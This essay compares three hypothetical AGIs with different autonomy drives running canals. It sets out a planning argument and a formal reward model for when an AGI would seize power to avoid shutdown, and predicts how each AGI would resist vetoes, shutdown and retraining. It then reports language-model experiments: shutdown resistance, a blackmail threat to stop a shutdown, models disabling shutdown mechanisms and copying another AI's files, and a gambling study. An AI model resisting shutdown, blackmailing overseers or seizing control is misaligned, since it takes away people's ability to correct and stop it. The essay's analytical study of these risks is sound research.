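Suppose three AGIs each manage a canal and are identical except for what they have learned to want. The options AGI wants to have many options, the influence AGI wants to make a difference to what happens, and the felt-control AGI wants to feel in control. All three keep the water at the right level and the boats moving, and for the first few months the canals' owner might see no difference between them.

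### Three AGIs on a canal

The options AGI collects things it may never use. It asks for the passwords to the neighbouring canal, saves money, and rents spare computers in case it needs them. It also puts off decisions it can't reverse. If the owner wants to fill in a disused branch, the AGI argues for leaving it open, even though no boat has used it for thirty years. This caution makes it less likely to demolish something people will miss. But the AGI is protecting its own options, so it would dislike any agreement that limited what it could do later, including an agreement to accept human oversight.

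An agent that seeks empowerment would gain as much of it from controlling a hundredth canal as from the first, if each canal has ten separate gates, so its appetite for control would not wear off. Empowerment grows only with the logarithm of the number of results an agent can produce, so going from 1,000 results to 2,000 adds one bit, the same as going from 4 to 8. But separate controls multiply the results. Ten gates that can each be open or shut have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings, which is 10 bits, and ten gates on the next canal add another 10 bits.

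The influence AGI spends money that the options AGI would save, because money makes no difference until somebody uses it. It would rather open a gate itself than let an automatic mechanism do it, and it might switch off a working mechanism. It gains very little from leaving a healthy canal alone, because the canal would have been fine without it. In the extreme case, it would resemble a firefighter who starts fires to put them out. It also has no particular objection to irreversible acts, such as demolishing a lock, because they make a lasting difference.

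Whether the influence AGI would want the next canal depends on what kind of influence it has learned to want. Lammers and colleagues found that people mostly want control over their own lives, and an AGI with the same limit might leave the neighbours alone. But it isn't obvious what an AGI's own life includes. It might include its electricity supply and its owner's decisions about its budget, since both affect it a great deal.

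The felt-control AGI might settle for a small world that it can master. A real canal is frustrating to run because boats arrive late and leaves block the sluices. A simulated canal that always behaved as predicted would give the AGI more of the feeling it wants, and would fit on one computer. This AGI might neglect the real canal, but it has no obvious reason to take over other people's canals.

The copied drive seems most likely to produce an AGI that wants influence it can see. This AGI would behave like a mixture of the influence AGI and the felt-control AGI. It would work on the real canal but prefer opening gates to inspecting the foundations, because a year of good inspection work might produce nothing visible.

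### Why the felt-control AGI might still take over

Byrnes warns against picturing a wireheading AI as a person in the middle of a drug high, who is too busy feeling good to plot anything. He grants that this picture is partly right, since a reward signal stuck at a very high value would make planning impossible. But the AGI does its planning beforehand. Applied to the canal, his argument goes like this:

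1. The felt-control AGI considers spending all its time in the simulation and finds the idea attractive.
2. It thinks further ahead and predicts that the owner will notice the neglected canal, shut the AGI down and make sure that it can't return to the simulation.
3. The plan now looks much worse, so the AGI looks for one in which nobody can interrupt it.
4. It considers seizing control of its surroundings, the power grid or the whole world, or building a second AI to stand guard while it enjoys the simulation.

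Even an AGI with very modest wishes could have a reason to take power from everybody else, just as a man who wants only a quiet hut may buy the whole valley to keep it quiet.

The argument requires the AGI to have foresight, because an AGI that didn't expect the owner to intervene would just start the simulation. The AGI must also care about the signal it will receive later. If it wants only to feel in control right now, losing the feeling next month gives it no reason to act today. On Byrnes's account of learning, a brain-like AGI would care about its future signals only if it had learned to. If its wireheading drive were weak, its other desires might outweigh the attraction of a takeover.

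Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, offers a simple model of this choice. An AGI receives one unit of reward at each step. As long as people remain in charge, they shut it down permanently with probability p at each step. Taking over costs the AGI C units but makes it safe for ever. A number γ, between 0 and 1, represents its patience, so that a unit of reward one step from now is worth γ units today. Taking over is worth it if

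C < γ / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p))

The first fraction is the value of the rewards after a takeover, and the second is the value of the rewards the AGI can expect if it leaves people in charge. For a patient AGI with a γ of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown at each step, the difference is 99 − 50.25 = 48.75, so it would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to avoid the risk of shutdown. With a γ of 0.9 and a 10% chance of shutdown, it would give up only 3.7. With a γ of 0.5, the difference is negative even when the chance of shutdown is 50%, so the AGI wouldn't take over even if it had to give up nothing extra to do so.

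If people never shut down the felt-control AGI, its net gain from a takeover is −1 however patient it is, because it would lose one step's reward during the takeover and gain nothing. So what the AGI expects its owner to do matters as much as how far ahead it looks.

Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If failure meant immediate shutdown, the patient AGI in the example would need at least a 51% chance of success (50.25 / 99), even if the attempt itself carried no penalty. Learning to control a simulated canal would do little to prepare an AGI to seize a power grid.

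Saklakov also argues that nearly any AGI whose goals ignore human interests would try to avoid shutdown. His argument relies on a theorem about randomly drawn reward functions, but developers don't choose reward functions at random. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects more broadly that staying switched on may serve one of an agent's goals and conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. A developer who copied the autonomy drive would probably have copied some kinder drives as well, and the wireheading argument doesn't establish which would prevail.

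### How each AGI would react to oversight

The three AGIs would object to different parts of the owner's supervision. The table gives predictions based on what each one wants, ignoring any other desires it may have.

| What the supervisor does | Options AGI | Influence AGI | Felt-control AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors it silently | Doesn't mind, unless it expects new restrictions | Doesn't mind, unless it expects interference | Doesn't react unless it finds out |
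| Vetoes some actions | Objects, even if it would never take those actions | Objects if it wants to take them | Objects when it thinks about the veto |
| Refuses its requests often | Objects to having fewer options, however politely the supervisor refuses | Argues, or looks for work where nobody refuses | Objects to each reminder, and may stop asking |
| Puts it in a convincing simulation | Objects if it finds out and wants real options | Objects if it finds out | Accepts, if the feeling survives the discovery |
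| Shuts it down | Resists, especially if the shutdown is permanent | Resists less if its work will last | Resists if it cares about feeling in control later |
| Retrains its autonomy drive | Resists if it would give up options afterwards | Resists if it would abandon its projects afterwards | Resists or welcomes it, depending on how it judges the new feeling |

Suppose an AGI has ten possible actions, each with a different result, and the supervisor would veto four of them. The AGI doesn't want to take any of those four.

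The options AGI goes from ten available actions to six, or from 3.3 bits (log₂ 10) to 2.6 bits (log₂ 6). It therefore has a reason to object to the veto, even though the supervisor will never need to use it.

The influence AGI was going to repair a gate and open two others, and it still can. The canal ends up in the same state as it would have without the veto, so the veto doesn't change the AGI's influence through the actions it wants to take.

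The felt-control AGI loses more the more often it thinks about the veto. Suppose its felt control is 8 on a ten-point scale but drops to 5 whenever it thinks about the veto. If it never does, it loses nothing. If it does so a fifth of the time, its average falls to 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.4. A supervisor who mentioned the veto every morning would make this AGI unhappier without restricting it any further.

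These results hold only while the AGI's wants stay the same. If the influence AGI has a 5% chance each month of starting to want one of the four actions, it has a 46% chance of doing so within a year. Given that chance, a far-sighted influence AGI would object to the veto in advance. An AGI that had inherited human reactance might start to want the four actions because they were off limits.

The reaction to shutdown could also depend on how people ask for it. Thorstad describes his dog picking up something disgusting that it would like to eat, but dropping it when asked. An AGI could likewise prefer to keep running and still prefer to stop once somebody asks. An urgent request is also evidence that carrying on would do harm, which matters to an AGI that cares about the effects of its actions. But if the AGI has a copied autonomy drive, an order to stop may also feel like a loss of control,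 which could give it an urge to carry on.

Some researchers hope to avoid resistance by training agents to have no preference between long and short runs. In Thorstad's example, an agent has two moves to collect coins, and pressing a button gives it three more moves. An ordinary agent presses the button to collect more coins, while an agent trained to be neutral is as likely to stop after two moves as after five. Thorstad objects that such agents give up too much useful work. Not caring how long it runs also wouldn't stop an AGI with an autonomy drive from fighting a veto while it was running.

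A felt-control AGI that maximised its future signal would welcome retraining that kept the signal high all the time. Its owner might want to use such retraining to curb the AGI's ambition, but the AGI would then have a high signal to protect, and if it could still plan, Byrnes's argument would apply again.

### Would cosmetic choices keep the peace?

An easier remedy would be to give the AGI more choices that don't matter. After vetoing four actions, the owner could bring it back to ten options by letting it choose the colour of the signal lamps, the order of the inspections, the wording of the daily report and the name of the maintenance boat.

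That might satisfy an options AGI that only counted its choices, but not one that wanted particular powers back. It would do little for the influence AGI, which doesn't care what the boat is called. The felt-control AGI might enjoy choosing the name and think less about the veto.

These choices are trivial but real. If the owner instead asked the AGI to plan next year's dredging after signing a contract that fixed the dates, the AGI would feel in control only because he had deceived it. An AGI that reads the company's files could well find the contract. If it had a 2% chance of finding out each week, it would have a 65% chance of finding out within a year.

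If the AGI discovered its owner's comforting lie, it would lose the pleasure of planning the dredging. It would also have less reason to believe him when he promised to switch it on again after a repair, so a lie meant to make it accept oversight could make taking over more attractive. In Saklakov's model, a patient AGI with a γ of 0.99 would give up about 8 steps' worth of reward for a takeover if it put the chance of permanent shutdown at 0.1% per step. If discovering the lie made it raise that estimate to 1%, it would give up almost 49.

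Fake choices would also mislead the owner. He might take the AGI's good mood as a sign that it accepts his supervision, when it has never faced a real restriction on anything it wanted. If it discovered that the choices were fake, it might go on looking pleased while it considered what to do.

The owner could offer the trivial choices openly, explaining which decisions belong to the AGI and which don't. This is safer because the AGI would have nothing hidden to discover, although an options AGI might keep asking for more menus. He could also put the AGI in full charge of one short stretch of canal where mistakes would do little harm. All three AGIs would get some of what they want, but every success would also reward the AGI for having real influence, and it might come to want a longer stretch.

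### What current language models can show

Nobody has built a brain-like AGI, but researchers can test today's language models. These models learn to predict text, most of it written by humans, and then get further training to make them useful. Some have resisted shutdown, even though their developers don't set out to give them an autonomy drive.

The best-known experiment is by Palisade Research, which published its results in September 2025, according to BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*. As Thorstad describes it, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and, partway through, told each model that asking for the next problem would trigger its shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

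How often the models resisted shutdown depended heavily on their instructions. When the researchers told them to allow the shutdown, GPT-5 resisted in 0% of runs and o3 in 2%, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. When they told Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over all others, its rate fell to 2%.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined the written reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same setting and concluded that the model was making a misguided attempt to finish what it saw as its main task. The model stopped resisting when it was clearly told that allowing the shutdown came first. Thorstad adds that three leading models also stopped resisting when they learned that the purpose of the shutdown was to wipe them and install a more capable system. If they had valued their own options, one would expect them to resist more, since being wiped is worse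 than being interrupted. But a clear instruction could have masked a weak drive.

In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 pm. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. But *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind later traced such behaviour largely to prompts that stressed how important the model's goal was. Without that emphasis, the risk fell to almost nothing.

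Kahn mainly discusses a 2026 study from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz. The researchers gave seven models jobs at a fictional company, where each had to grade another AI's work or manage the files that contained that AI. Doing the job properly would lead to the other AI's shutdown. Nobody asked the models to prevent this, but all seven sometimes tried. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had previously worked well with the other AI. Gemini 3 Pro copied the other AI's files to another server in up to 97% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse the task openly, calling it unethical.

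An autonomy drive doesn't obviously predict that a model would protect another AI from shutdown, because the model keeps its own options when the other AI shuts down. An AGI that seeks influence might protect a useful colleague, but the models also protected uncooperative AIs, though less often. Gemini 3 Pro also disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when another AI was present, compared with 1% when none was. A plain desire to stay in control should have been present in both cases.

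The researchers don't know why the models protect other AIs. They suggest that the models may have picked up a protective pattern from human text, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents (Rogelberg, 2026, *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*). *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication, supports explanations like these. When the model had to grade a human employee who would lose his job for a low score, it protected him about as much as it protected an AI.

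The replication tested five of the original models and found the same direction of effect in most scenarios. The rates are less dependable. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had rates within 10 percentage points of the originals, but Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original researchers didn't reproduce their own published figures when they ran Gemini 3 Flash again with the same setup.

### What language models do with freedom to bet

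A study of gambling bears more directly on control. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, had six models play a simulated slot machine. The machine paid three times the stake on 30% of plays, so players lost an average of 10 cents per dollar bet. Each model started with $100 and could stop at any time. In some games it had to bet $10 each time, and in others it could bet anything from $5 to $100.

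Every model went bankrupt more often when it chose the size of its bets. Bankruptcy rates ranged from 0% to 3.1% with fixed bets and from about 5% to 72% with free choice. Larger bets explain part of the difference, so Lee and colleagues also tested three of the models with the fixed bet set to the maximum allowed under free choice. The models that chose their bets still went bankrupt more often, by 7 to 45 percentage points depending on that maximum.

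In a further test of one model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, bankruptcy was far more common when the model could pick a new stake every round. It went bankrupt in 85% of those games, compared with 5% when it picked a stake once and had to keep it, and 2% when the experimenters set the stake at $70. With a fixed stake it usually stopped after its first loss, but when it could change the stake it kept playing for about 16 rounds.

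Asking models to set their own goals also raised the risk. In a related investment game, about 36% of games ended in bankruptcy when the prompt asked for this, compared with 19% when it didn't. The models often raised their targets as they played.

Lee and colleagues list Langer's illusion of control among the mistakes that human gamblers make, and they found wording typical of several such mistakes in the models' reasoning during the riskier games. But a model trained on gamblers' stories can write like a gambler without having the same illusion. More importantly, the experimenters assigned the models free or fixed bets. Unlike the people in Munuera and colleagues' experiments, the models never had to choose between the two, so the study shows how they used the freedom to bet but doesn't show whether they wanted it.

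### Three explanations that predict the same behaviour

Resistance to shutdown fits at least three explanations. A model trying to finish a task will resist because it can't finish once it is off. A model that imitates human text may resist because people in stories and computers in science fiction resist being locked up. A model with an autonomy drive would resist because shutdown ends its options, its influence and any feeling of control. In most experiments, all three would produce the same behavior.

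A model may also keep gambling for different reasons. A model told to make money may keep playing to reach its target, an imitator may chase its losses as gamblers do, and a model that likes control may enjoy setting the next bet. Lee and colleagues tested imitation by adding an example game in which the player kept raising his bets, which increased bankruptcy in only one of six comparisons. This shows that models rarely copied the example, but they could still have learned the habit from human text in training.

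An experimenter could separate a desire for control from the goal of completing a task by using a task that goes better when the model gives up control. Suppose a model expects to solve 60 of 100 problems, and another program would solve more. The model can submit its own answers or the program's, and it keeps running either way, so avoiding shutdown gives it no reason to keep control. If its only goal is to solve the problems, it should hand over as soon as the program is expected to solve more than 60. If it hands over only when the program is expected to solve at least 75, it is giving up about 15 correct answers to make the decisions itself. This closely resembles the delegation experiment by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, with solved problems in place of money.

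A model that only imitates people could still hold out, because people do. To test for that, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same text, give one copy extra reward for having control in simple games that never mention freedom or choice, and then offer both the hundred problems. If both gave up 15 answers, the extra reward would have made no difference, and the text or the rest of their shared training would be the more likely cause. If only the rewarded copy did, the researchers would have produced something like an autonomy drive and could see how its behaviour differs from an ordinary model's.

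They could also look inside the model for a pattern that accompanies control. To test whether that pattern was an autonomy drive, they would have to strengthen or weaken it and check whether the model then gave up more or fewer than 15 answers, because a pattern can predict behavior without affecting it. In two of their models, Lee and colleagues found internal patterns that partly predicted how aggressively the model would bet. Strengthening the pattern that best predicted the bets didn't change them, but a different pattern, calculated from the difference between the model's bold and cautious bets, did.
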